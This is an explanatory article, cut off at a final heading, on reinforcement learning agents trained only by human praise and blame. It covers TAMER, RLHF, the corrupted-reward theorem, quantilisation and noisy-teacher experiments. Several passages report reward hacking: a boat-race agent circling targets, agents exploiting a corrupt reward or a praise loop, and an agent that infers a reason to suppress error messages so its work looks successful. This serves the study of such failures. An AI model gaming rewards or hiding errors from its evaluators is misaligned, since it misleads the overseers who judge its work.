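# Human feedback in place of environment reward: how noisy or biased teachers mislead reinforcement learning

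## What does it mean for human feedback to replace the reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. A programmer usually writes the rule that produces the reward, which might be based on a video game's score or a sensor that detects when a robot's gripper has closed on an object. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent and helps train it, most simply by praising or punishing what it does. Some systems add this feedback to the programmed reward, while others use it as the only reward, in which case the teacher's mistakes directly affect what the agent learns.

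### Basic terms

For example, a robot might start in square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5, and have to learn to reach a door at square 5. Its *state* is its current situation, here the number of the square it is in. Its *actions* are the moves it can make, here one square left or one square right (in square 1, moving left leaves it where it is). A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, which *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines as the probability of selecting each action in every state. The best policy in this corridor is to go right in every square. The *environment reward* is the numeric reward that the task itself defines, here 1 for the step that takes the robot to the door and 0 for every other step.

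A reinforcement learning agent normally maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much weight future rewards get. With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from square 1 reaches the door on its fourth step, for a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. If it first wastes two steps bumping against the wall, the return drops to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and researchers call the agent *myopic*. With this environment reward, a myopic robot in squares 1 to 3 has no basis for choosing a direction, because neither gives an immediate reward.

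The *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For "go right everywhere" and γ = 0.9, the values of squares 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. In square 3, a step right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a step left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. A robot that has learned these values can choose well even when no action brings an immediate reward. Learning these values is slow, because in a standard method such as Q-learning, the first arrival at the door raises only the value of stepping right in square 4, and the robot needs further visits to spread that gain back to square 3 and beyond.

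In an *episodic* task the run ends, here at the door. Later rewards don't count towards its return, and the robot starts a new run from square 1. In a *continuing* task the run doesn't end. If the experimenter carries the robot back to square 1 and continues the same run, rewards from the next trip also count towards the return of this one, at a discount.

### Three uses for a teacher's feedback

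Now a person stands beside the corridor with two buttons, "good" and "bad". Pressing "good" gives +1 and pressing "bad" gives −1. These numbers are the *human reward*. The robot's designer can use them in three ways.

One way to use the presses is to add them to the environment reward. Najar and Chetouani write the sum as $R' = R + R^h$, where $R$ is the environment reward and $R^h$ is the human reward. This is *reward shaping*. The human reward speeds up learning, while the reward at the door stays in place and the designer still judges the robot by it. (One kind, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.) Another way is to remove the environment reward and let the robot maximise human reward alone, which is *reward replacement*. The designer can also use the presses as guidance instead of reward, letting them directly affect the choice of action or the way the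 policy changes.

In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) sorts existing methods along these lines. TAMER, the best-known system for learning from button presses, counts as replacement. COACH and policy shaping count as guidance. COACH treats each press as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, while policy shaping treats it as a label on the action. The framework has another class for methods that spread an existing task reward differently over time or score the same behaviour against a different goal.

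Bahrpeyma defines these classes for the review, and the older literature does not follow them. Najar and Chetouani list work built on TAMER's model under reward shaping, since the model can be added to an environment reward when there is one. TAMER's inventors used "shaping" in another sense, from animal training, where a trainer rewards closer and closer approximations to the desired behaviour. Bahrpeyma's division is more useful for thinking about bad teachers because it separates methods by what happens to the environment reward. If human reward is added to a correct reward, one can ask whether the sum still has the same best policy. That question has no general answer when human reward replaces the environment reward, because nothing in the algorithm ties the human reward to the task.

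### How TAMER works

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone remove the reward function from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and assume instead that the trainer has in mind a function $H(s,a)$, which rates how good action $a$ is in state $s$. The agent learns an estimate of this function, $\hat{H}$, from the trainer's key presses. This estimate is called the *reward model*.

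First the agent has to work out which action a key press refers to. With a slow agent this is easy. In the Tetris experiments the agent made less than one move per second, so a press could only mean the last placement. In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain speed, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can react. Knox and Stone therefore treated the delay as a probability distribution with density $f$, and gave each recent time step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the press was meant for it:

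$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

Here $t_{i-1}$ and $t_i$ are how many seconds ago the step ended and began. For Mountain Car, they assumed every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier, less than the shortest assumed delay. The step before it gets 0.25 of the credit, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

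The agent then learns to predict the human reward by regression, which fits a function to data. It describes each state and action by a list of features and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of them, with the features of recent steps mixed in proportion to their credit. It compares the prediction with the trainer's actual press and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The agent does not update when the trainer presses nothing. Knox and Stone chose this because a silent trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent is already good enough.

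In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest predicted human reward, $\arg\max_a \hat{H}(s,a)$, without considering later rewards. So TAMER is myopic in the sense above, with γ = 0.

The corridor robot can predict the teacher's press using one weight for each pair of square and direction. All weights start at 0, and each update closes half the gap between the prediction and the press. In square 3 the robot happens to step left. The teacher presses "bad" (−1), so the weight for "left in 3" falls to −0.5. The next time the robot is in square 3, it steps right because that prediction is higher, at 0. The teacher presses "good" (+1), and the weight for "right in 3" rises to 0.5, then to 0.75 after another "good" press, approaching 1 with further presses. The robot never needs to try actions at random, because a "bad" press for the wrong move is enough to make it try another.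 Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their tasks, but they note that it fails if there are actions the trainer does not know about or cannot judge.

A myopic agent can learn from human feedback, even though the myopic robot with the door reward could not find its way, because the teacher has already looked ahead. A person praises a step to the right in square 1 because it leads to the door three steps later. This is also why Knox and Stone hold that $H$ is not an exact stand-in for an environment reward. $H$ labels the action as good or bad, whereas an environment reward leaves the agent to discover what the action leads to. This makes learning fast but requires the person to look ahead.

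It also means that $\hat{H}$ need not be accurate to be useful. It only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. Praise that varies in strength does no harm as long as the better action still ranks higher, but a mistake that reverses the order changes what the robot does.

Agents trained with TAMER usually learn quickly, but their peak performance depends on the trainer. In Tetris, agents trained by nine people cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. One earlier learning method cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Two methods that search directly for good policies cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by nineteen people collected, on average, more environment reward over twenty episodes than two tuned agents that learned directly from that reward. The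 five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than one of those two.

### Before and after TAMER

Cobot, a predecessor of TAMER, was a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues trained it on 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months in 2000. Cobot fed the human reward directly into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which passed it back to earlier states and actions. Cobot did not build the kind of model TAMER uses.

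*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to raw screen images by replacing the weighted sum of features with a deep neural network. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, giving on the order of a thousand signals, and six of them ended up with an agent that played better than they did. To learn this much from so little feedback, the system stored all presses, including mistaken ones, and learned from them repeatedly.

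The Bowling experiment also shows that the rule for assigning credit can be wrong. Trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell, so they gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw or spin they were judging. Warnell and colleagues' main system allowed for delays of up to four seconds. When they tried a distribution of much shorter delays, suggested by the original TAMER work, the agents learned less well. The comparison was small, with nine trainers against eight, but a plausible explanation is that the trainers gave the same sort of judgements as before and the software attached them to the wrong moments.

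Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is widely used to fine-tune large language models, has the same structure but uses comparisons instead of key presses. People pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score highly on the reward model. Bahrpeyma puts RLHF in the same class as TAMER, but its reward model usually scores a whole response rather than a single action, so a judgement about one bad sentence also applies to the rest of the response.

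### Why anyone does without an environment reward

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer has to foresee every obstacle the agent may meet and settle every trade-off between goals in advance. They cite an agent in a boat race that earned the most reward by hitting targets along the track, so it never tried to finish the race. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, add that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem, and that where success is a matter of taste, a true reward function may not exist. Cobot, for example, could change the subject, introduce two users to each other or start a round of word play, but no formula could predict when the people present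 would enjoy that.

The other main reason is that people who cannot program can still tell good behaviour from bad. At least a quarter of Knox and Stone's trainers had never learned to program. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. A trainer does not have to be good at the task either, as the Bowling players showed. Knox and Stone give the example of helicopter piloting, which most people could judge but few could demonstrate.

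Sometimes an environment reward exists but is too sparse to learn from. Bowling has a clear score, yet the two standard deep reinforcement learning methods that Warnell and colleagues ran for comparison learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. Earlier results suggested that even 50 to 100 million training steps would not have been enough.

### What the agent maximises and what the teacher wants

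The TAMER experiments had an environment reward, but the agents never saw it. Knox and Stone told the trainers about the reward, asked them to train for the highest total, and afterwards used it to score the agents. Each agent had to learn in a way that, in the paper's words, "maximizes performance (which it cannot measure)".

The *task objective* is what the teacher wants done, such as clearing lines in Tetris or getting the robot to the door, and it is the standard for judging the result. The *learning objective* is the quantity the algorithm maximises, such as the predicted human reward for the next action. The two differ even when the teacher is excellent, and the designer has some choice about the learning objective. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) kept human reward but varied what the agent did with it, including the discount factor, to find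 learning objectives that lead to the behaviour the trainer intends. For the corridor robot, two such objectives are maximising the next press and maximising the discounted sum of all future presses. Both take the robot to the door if the teacher is flawless, but they may not if the teacher makes mistakes.

Teachers make two kinds of error, which affect learning differently. The first is *random error*, or noise, which averages out if the teacher judges the same action often enough. Suppose the teacher in the corridor hits the wrong button one time in ten. The average press is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for a step right and −0.8 for a step left, so a step right still scores higher, although the robot may be misled until enough presses have come in. Cobot's feedback also contained errors. Some users rewarded or punished it for fixed replies that were not among the actions it was learning to take,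 and the software credited those signals to whichever learned action had come last. Isbell and colleagues treat these stray signals as noise, which is reasonable as long as they fall about equally on all the learned actions.

*Systematic error*, or bias, follows a pattern and remains however much feedback the agent collects. For example, Metz and colleagues describe people who give more positive than negative feedback when they rate behaviour. In the extreme case, a teacher who wants to encourage the robot rates every move "good". The predictions for left and right both settle at +1, and a thousand more presses will not separate them. This teacher is perfectly consistent, so consistency does not show that feedback is correct.

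Noise is also easier to detect than bias. As Metz and colleagues explain, one can estimate the scatter in a teacher's judgements by asking for the same judgement several times. Estimating bias requires comparing the feedback with known correct answers. In an experiment, the hidden environment reward can supply those answers. Outside the laboratory they are usually missing, often for the same reason that the designer turned to a human teacher.

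## Can an agent tell that its teacher is wrong if it has no other reward?

An agent can detect random errors by asking its teacher for the same judgement several times and checking whether the answers differ. If the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the answers will agree, and the agent generally cannot tell that they are wrong.

### Two worlds with the same feedback

A household robot sorting rubbish can put a yoghurt pot in the recycling bin (action A) or in the general waste (action B). The teacher wants it to follow the local council's recycling rules, and she presses "good" for A and "bad" for B. In World 1, the council recycles yoghurt pots, so she is right. In World 2, the council has stopped taking them and she hasn't heard, so she is wrong about every pot.

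The robot gets the same presses in both worlds and never sees what happens at the recycling plant. Any method that learns from the presses alone will therefore learn to recycle in both worlds, which is right for every pot in World 1 and wrong for every pot in World 2.

It does not help to program the robot with some suspicion. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that it is in World 1. By Bayes' rule, its odds after seeing the presses $D$ are

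$$\frac{P(W_1 \mid D)}{P(W_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid W_1)}{P(D \mid W_2)} \times \frac{P(W_1)}{P(W_2)}$$

The presses are equally likely in both worlds, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds stay at nine to one, however many presses the agent receives. Recycling is a sensible choice at those odds, but the agent's confidence in it came entirely from the designer.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

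Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a general version of this. Their model is the *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. Like an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, it has states, actions and probabilities of moving from one state to another. It also has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state, and a corruption function $C$ that turns the true reward into the one the agent observes:

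$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

$C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged in states where nothing is wrong. In World 2, $C$ changes the reward for "pot in the recycling bin" from a true value of 0 to 1, and the reward for "pot in the general waste" from a true value of 1 to 0. Because the function is fixed, it describes systematic error, which could come from a broken sensor, a software bug or a person.

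Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is the true reward that the best policy for a given world would have collected over $t$ steps, minus what the agent collected. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in whichever world is worst for it. Suppose the agent has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. Then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

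$$\text{worst-case regret}(\pi) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi'} \; \text{worst-case regret}(\pi')$$

In other words, the cleverest policy can at best halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror image. A state with true reward $r$ in the original has true reward $1 - r$ in the mirror, and the mirror's corruption function cancels the change, so the observed rewards are identical and the agent acts the same way in both. At each step its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over $t$ steps they add up to $t$, and the best policy in the mirror is the worst in the original. The agent's two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies' total true rewards. At least one regret must be half that gap or more, and applying this to the world with the widest gap gives the theorem.

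Worlds 1 and 2 are a mirror pair. Over 100 pots, the best policy in each world earns 100 and the worst earns 0. A robot that always recycles has a regret of 0 in World 1 and 100 in World 2. If it tosses a coin for each pot, its expected regret is 50 in both worlds. No policy has an expected regret below 50 in both.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and it counts a world in which the teacher gets everything backwards as much as one in which she is right. An agent can still do well on average if it has good reason to trust its teacher, but that reason must come from something other than the feedback.

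Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a cautious rule. When feedback leaves several rewards equally plausible, the agent chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Under this rule, the bin robot tosses the coin, so it missorts about half the pots even in World 1, where the teacher is right. The rule is therefore of little use until something else has ruled out some of the rewards.

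### What can break the deadlock

One way to shorten the list is to limit where errors can occur. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are "safe", with rewards that are certainly correct, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. Human error is often local in this way. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz describe a teacher who does not understand a robot arm's joint limits, so her feedback is wrong near those limits and right elsewhere. Their correction method, REPaIR, still relies on a correct environment reward, and they cite the theorem to justify this.

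A limit of this kind is not enough. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and treats them only as evidence about the true reward. They make its task easy by letting it reach any state and stay there, and by giving many states a high true reward. Even so, with $n$ risky states, its average regret per step can reach $1 - 1/n$, or 0.99 out of a possible 1 when $n$ is 100. After exploring, the agent settles on the state that looks best, but its observations are also consistent with a world in which that state is corrupt. A teacher who misjudges only two behaviours in a hundred can therefore still mislead the agent badly if one of them is the behaviour she rates highest.

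The agent does much better if it can learn about a state's reward while in another state. In ordinary reinforcement learning it sees a state's reward only when it is in that state, so it cannot check an inflated reward against other observations. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. If the robot can ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is good, the short circuit does not affect the answer. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each one either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case it takes a majority vote. With one corrupt state, observations from three states suffice because at least two are correct and agree.

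This works for faulty sensors because the fault depends on where the robot is, whereas a person's mistake usually depends on what she is judging. The teacher in World 2 gives the same wrong answer about yoghurt pots in the kitchen and in the garden, so three copies of that answer win the vote. Everitt and colleagues accept that human misjudgement probably needs different assumptions.

Errors of sight are an exception. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes praised it when the hand was only in front of the ball. A second camera angle would have exposed this mistake, so here a teacher can supply the outside information herself by looking again. She can also supply safe cases by checking some of her judgements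 against a reliable source, such as the council's current list.

Asking more people helps less than one might hope. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an agent that receives judgements from $M$ sources in each of $K$ episodes. They add up how far each source's probability of preferring one behaviour to another strays from that of an ideal judge, and call the cap on this total $\omega$. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the best regret that any method can guarantee grows like

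$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

With 10,000 episodes, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10. But if every source is off by 0.05 per episode, $\omega$ is 500, and adding sources doesn't reduce it. This is the worst case, in which the sources share a bias. Teachers with unrelated blind spots could correct one another, but the designer would need to know that the blind spots are unrelated.

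### Choosing at random among good options

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as a safer alternative to maximising, needs no extra feedback. A quantilising agent picks at random from the options that score well, instead of taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the danger of maximising with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, while an agent that optimises as hard as it can may end up choosing only among bad apples.

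In the simplest version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose that $q$ of $N$ states are corrupt and that at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of all states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most $q / ((1-\delta)N)$, and any other pick earns at least $\delta$ per step. Lowering the threshold makes a corrupt pick less likely but also lowers the reward the agent can count on. The best balance is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/N}$, which keeps the average regret per step to at most

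$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\right)^2$$

If one of a thousand states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97, at least 32 states pass it, and the regret is at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and each goal square had a true reward of 0.9. With four goal squares, a Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt square and averaged a true reward of less than 0.01. Quantilising agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one goal square, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results varied widely from run to run, as expected for an agent that picks a square and stays there.

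The method therefore works only if wrongly praised behaviours are rare among the praised ones. The agent cannot tell from the teacher's presses whether they are, and the method doesn't help the bin robot, because its teacher praises only one action. The threshold is also hard to set. *Embedded Agency* notes that taking more risk can seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

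### How much biased feedback can reveal

Recent theory looks at particular kinds of bias, where one might hope for better news than in the fully general case. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who keeps choosing among several options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. The user has a fixed bias: she recognises a success as a success with probability $u$, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. If an option really succeeds with probability $\mu$, she experiences a success rate of

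$$\nu = u\mu + v(1 - \mu)$$

A person who notices only half of all successes, and never mistakes a failure for one, will choose between options that succeed 80% and 60% of the time exactly as an unbiased person chooses between options that succeed 40% and 30% of the time. Nobody can tell the two people apart from their choices, however many are recorded. In simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices were right half the time, no better than guessing. This bias is harmless because the better option still looks better. But the formula also allows $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, which gives $\nu = 1 - \mu$ and reverses the order of the options, as in the mirror worlds.

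Biechy and colleagues can expose confirmation bias, in which a user discounts failures of an option she already believes in. The observer makes that option fail repeatedly, and an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulation, 16 forced failures separated the two almost completely. The test works because the observer knows that the results were failures, and that knowledge again comes from outside the user's behaviour. The test does not expose the person who misses half her successes, since she sees failures correctly. Biechy and colleagues have not tried it on people, and they would forbid fabricating outcomes outside the model.

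Knowing the teacher's bias exactly is not always enough either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a person who compares trajectories she only partly observes. A matrix $B$ holds the probability she gives to each full trajectory after seeing each set of observations. If $G$ is the true value of each trajectory, her choices depend only on $BG$. Adding any $G'$ with $BG' = 0$ to $G$ therefore leaves her feedback unchanged, and if some reward function could produce that change, unlimited feedback will not rule it out.

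In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and may suppress error messages. The log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed messages, so the teacher's feedback determines only the average value of the two outcomes. If the teacher thinks they are equally likely and the average is 5, both outcomes could be worth 5, or success without suppression could be worth 0 and success with it 10. An agent that infers the second pair of values has a reason to suppress messages. In another example there is no such ambiguity, and small errors in what the agent assumes about the teacher's beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers.

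### Can the person who sets the task be wrong about it?

All of this assumes that a teacher can be mistaken. One could object that the teacher defines the task, so whatever she praises is what she wants, and there is no separate "true reward".

The yoghurt pots seem to be a counterexample. If someone showed the teacher the council's new list, she would press the other button and call her earlier presses mistakes, so they were wrong by her own standard. A press is her report of what she wants, made with limited time, attention and sight.

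Lang and Forré give three reasons why the report can go wrong: a person may not see everything the agent did, may be unable to judge what she sees (whether a long mathematical proof is correct, for instance), or may not know her own values well enough to score it. They write the value of a behaviour and the feedback it receives as

$$\text{value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_i \varepsilon_i R_i$$

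Here $R_i$ is how much the person likes feature $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the degree to which the feature is actually present, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the degree to which she believes it is present. In the example of the hand in front of the ball, the single feature is "ball grasped", with $R = 1$, $\lambda = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. The behaviour is worth 0, but she gives it a reward of 1, though nothing is wrong with her values. A designer who knew what she believed could infer that she was praising grasping.

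The reply to the objection covers only judgements that the teacher would revise if she knew more, so it is weaker where preferences are unsettled. Suppose someone trains a robot to arrange her living room, and praises it for putting the sofa under the window one week and against the wall the next. If she had not noticed that the sofa blocked the radiator under the window, her earlier praise was a mistake that she would take back. But if her taste changed, or she likes both arrangements, nothing she could learn would make her take back either judgement. There is then no true reward against which her feedback could be wrong, and the formal results do not apply, because Lang and colleagues assume one evaluator with a fixed reward function, and Shi and colleagues measure every source against a single ideal objective.

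An agent cannot work out from behaviour alone which of its teacher's judgements are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of what a person wants and a "planner", the process that turns wants into actions, including all her biases. With a suitable planner, any behaviour fits any set of wants. A teacher who wants the pots recycled and gives sensible feedback presses the same buttons as one who wants the opposite and always gives the reverse of the feedback she should. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and an absurd one, in which the person wants nothing and merely happens to act this way, is simpler than the sensible one.

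They conclude that the designer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. A designer might decide, for example, that a judgement made after a second look overrides one made at a glance. Most people would accept that rule, but the robot could not have learned it from the presses.

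## How much random error can the agent tolerate?

In principle, an agent can learn from a teacher who presses the wrong button almost half the time, because random mistakes cancel out over enough presses. But the number of presses it needs rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. If the teacher gets blame wrong more often than praise, or makes most of her mistakes in particular states, random mistakes may not cancel out and can change what the agent learns, no matter how many times she presses.

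### How mistakes average out

Let $f$ be the correct feedback for an action, +1 if the action is good and −1 if it is bad. Suppose the teacher presses the wrong button with probability $p$. The agent then receives $f$ with probability $1-p$ and $-f$ with probability $p$, so the average press is

$$(1-p)f + p(-f) = (1-2p)f$$

At $p = 0.1$ this gives the 0.8 and −0.8 of the corridor example. At $p = 0.4$ the averages shrink to 0.2 and −0.2 but keep the right sign. At $p = 0.5$ both are 0, so the presses contain no information. Above 0.5 the signs reverse. A teacher who is wrong 90% of the time is therefore as informative as one who is wrong 10% of the time, if the agent knows which teacher it has.

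The agent never sees the true average, only the average of the presses so far. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that an average of $n$ independent values strays far from its expected value. Here it gives

$$P(\text{average has the wrong sign}) \;\leq\; e^{-n(1-2p)^2/2}$$

To push this chance down to 5%, the agent needs

$$n = \frac{2 \ln 20}{(1-2p)^2} \approx \frac{6}{(1-2p)^2}$$

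presses for the action in question. That comes to about 10 presses at $p = 0.1$, 38 at $p = 0.3$, 150 at $p = 0.4$ and 600 at $p = 0.45$. These numbers are on the safe side, because the inequality has to hold for any values between −1 and 1. For simple right-or-wrong presses, a majority vote of three is enough at $p = 0.1$, and about 65 presses are enough at $p = 0.4$. The steep rise is there on either count: each time the distance between $p$ and one half shrinks by half, the price roughly quadruples.

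A policy also consists of many judgements. A robot that judges 100 actions, with a 5% chance of error on each, gets about five wrong on average. For 95% confidence that all 100 are right, the same bound requires about 24 presses per action at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 0.4$ it requires about 380 per action, or 38,000 in total. Each trainer in the Bowling experiment gave only about a thousand.

All of this assumes the mistakes are independent. If the teacher loses track of the task for a minute and presses the wrong button thirty times, those thirty presses are much weaker evidence than thirty presses with unrelated mistakes.

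### Tests with simulated teachers

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) measured the harm from such errors on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot sorted eight objects into plain and patterned, which takes four steps per object without mistakes. In the other, it navigated a maze from as far as 24 steps from the goal. A simulated teacher preferred one action in each state and judged every move +1 or −1, and the program reversed each judgement with a fixed probability. The robot used each judgement to raise or lower its tendency to repeat that action in that state, without adding up future feedback.

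Najar and colleagues ran 1,000 training sessions per setting, first with feedback alone and then with feedback plus a correct environment reward. The table shows the number of steps by which the agent had learned the task in 99% of the successful sessions.

| Judgements reversed | Sorting, feedback only | Sorting, with reward | Maze, feedback only | Maze, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 503 | 393 | 393 |
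| 10% | 892 | 859 | 871 | 729 |
| 30% | 4,065 | 4,184 (12 sessions failed) | 5,681 | 5,163 |
| 50% | did not learn | did not learn | did not learn | did not learn |

By the formula above, raising the error rate from zero to 30% should multiply the number of steps needed by about six. The measured increase was about eightfold in sorting and fourteenfold in the maze. The difference is probably because a robot with one wrong preference in a maze wanders, which adds steps.

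Adding the correct environment reward helped surprisingly little. Feedback had more influence on learning because it arrived after every move, while the reward for reaching the goal spread back slowly through the maze. A maze robot with only the environment reward learned within about 25,000 steps, but when it also received feedback with 50% error, which is random, it did not learn at all. Najar and colleagues expect the reward to matter more when feedback is less frequent.

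Pooling feedback across states did help. In another version, the teacher also made gestures that stood for actions. The gestures were always correct, but the robot had to learn their meanings from the feedback. At 30% error, this cut the sorting time from 4,065 steps to 643 and the maze time from 5,681 to 135. The robot learned each gesture's meaning from all the states in which the teacher used it, so it had far fewer separate judgements to get right.

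In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested Deep COACH, which trains a neural network to repeat praised actions and avoid blamed ones. They trained agents without environment reward to balance a pole on a cart, land a simulated spacecraft, or fetch a key to unlock a door. A program with an expert policy judged the agent's actions at fixed intervals and reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its judgements.

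When feedback was unlimited, the pole-balancing agent learned even at 40% error, though slowly. With limited feedback it did much worse, and over time it lost what it had learned. The spacecraft agent showed the same pattern. In the door task at 40% error, the average score reached 0.4 after 50,000 steps with unlimited feedback and settled at about 0.2 with limited feedback. Errors do less harm in this task because even an untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by chance.

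Li and colleagues explain the unlimited case by the law of large numbers. As long as correct judgements outnumber wrong ones, their effect eventually dominates. In the limited case, the agent probably loses skill because it trains on the same stored judgements again and again. Without new judgements to offset the stored mistakes, a neural network can memorise them. The algorithm that gives the paper its name tries to find and reverse such mistakes. Training longer on the same feedback therefore does not make up for a lack of new feedback.

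### When praise and blame have different error rates

Both experiments reversed praise and blame equally often. A real teacher might be reluctant to press "bad". Suppose she reverses true praise with probability 0.1 and true blame with probability 0.3. A good action then averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a bad one averages −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. One formula covers both:

$$\text{average feedback} = 0.6f + 0.2$$

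With error rates $a$ for praise and $b$ for blame, the expected feedback becomes $(1-a-b)f + (b-a)$. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, this is $0.6f + 0.2$. The factor 0.6 weakens the signal, as before, and the new constant 0.2 adds a small reward to every action, good or bad.

For a myopic agent, which compares only the next press, the tip cancels out because both actions receive it. Agents that never experiment, like the corridor robot trained with TAMER, are an exception. The robot leaves a bad action only when the feedback it predicts for that action falls below the initial value of 0. If the teacher reversed more than half of her blame, a bad first move would average above 0, and the robot would keep making it without trying the alternative.

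The tip is also harmless in a continuing task with a discounted sum of feedback. Every policy collects it at every step for ever, so every return rises by the same amount:

$$0.2\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 this is 2, and adding 2 to every policy's return leaves the best policy in first place.

In an episodic task, the tips stop when the run ends, so the agent collects more of them in a longer run. Suppose the corridor robot is in square 4, one step from the door, and γ = 0.9. If the feedback is correct, the robot earns 1 by stepping through the door. Stepping left and then right again, over and over, earns it −1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + …, or about −0.53, so it goes through the door.

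With the teacher's unequal error rates, the door is worth 0.8 on average. Each trip left and back is worth −0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.32, and repeating it for ever is worth 0.32 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.68. The best policy is to walk up to the door and then step back and forth in front of it endlessly. This loop is a *positive circuit*, a path that returns to its starting point and earns more praise than blame. More feedback only brings the robot's estimates closer to the averages that favour the loop, so the teacher's random errors have the same effect as a bias.

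If the experimenter instead carries the robot from the door back to square 1 and lets the same run continue, always going right is worth 8 and the loop is still worth 1.68, so the door is again the better choice. In the episodic version, lowering the discount factor γ below about 0.82 also removes the problem. Equal error rates never cause this problem, because they add no constant to the reward and shrink every return by the same factor.

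### When the error rate depends on the state

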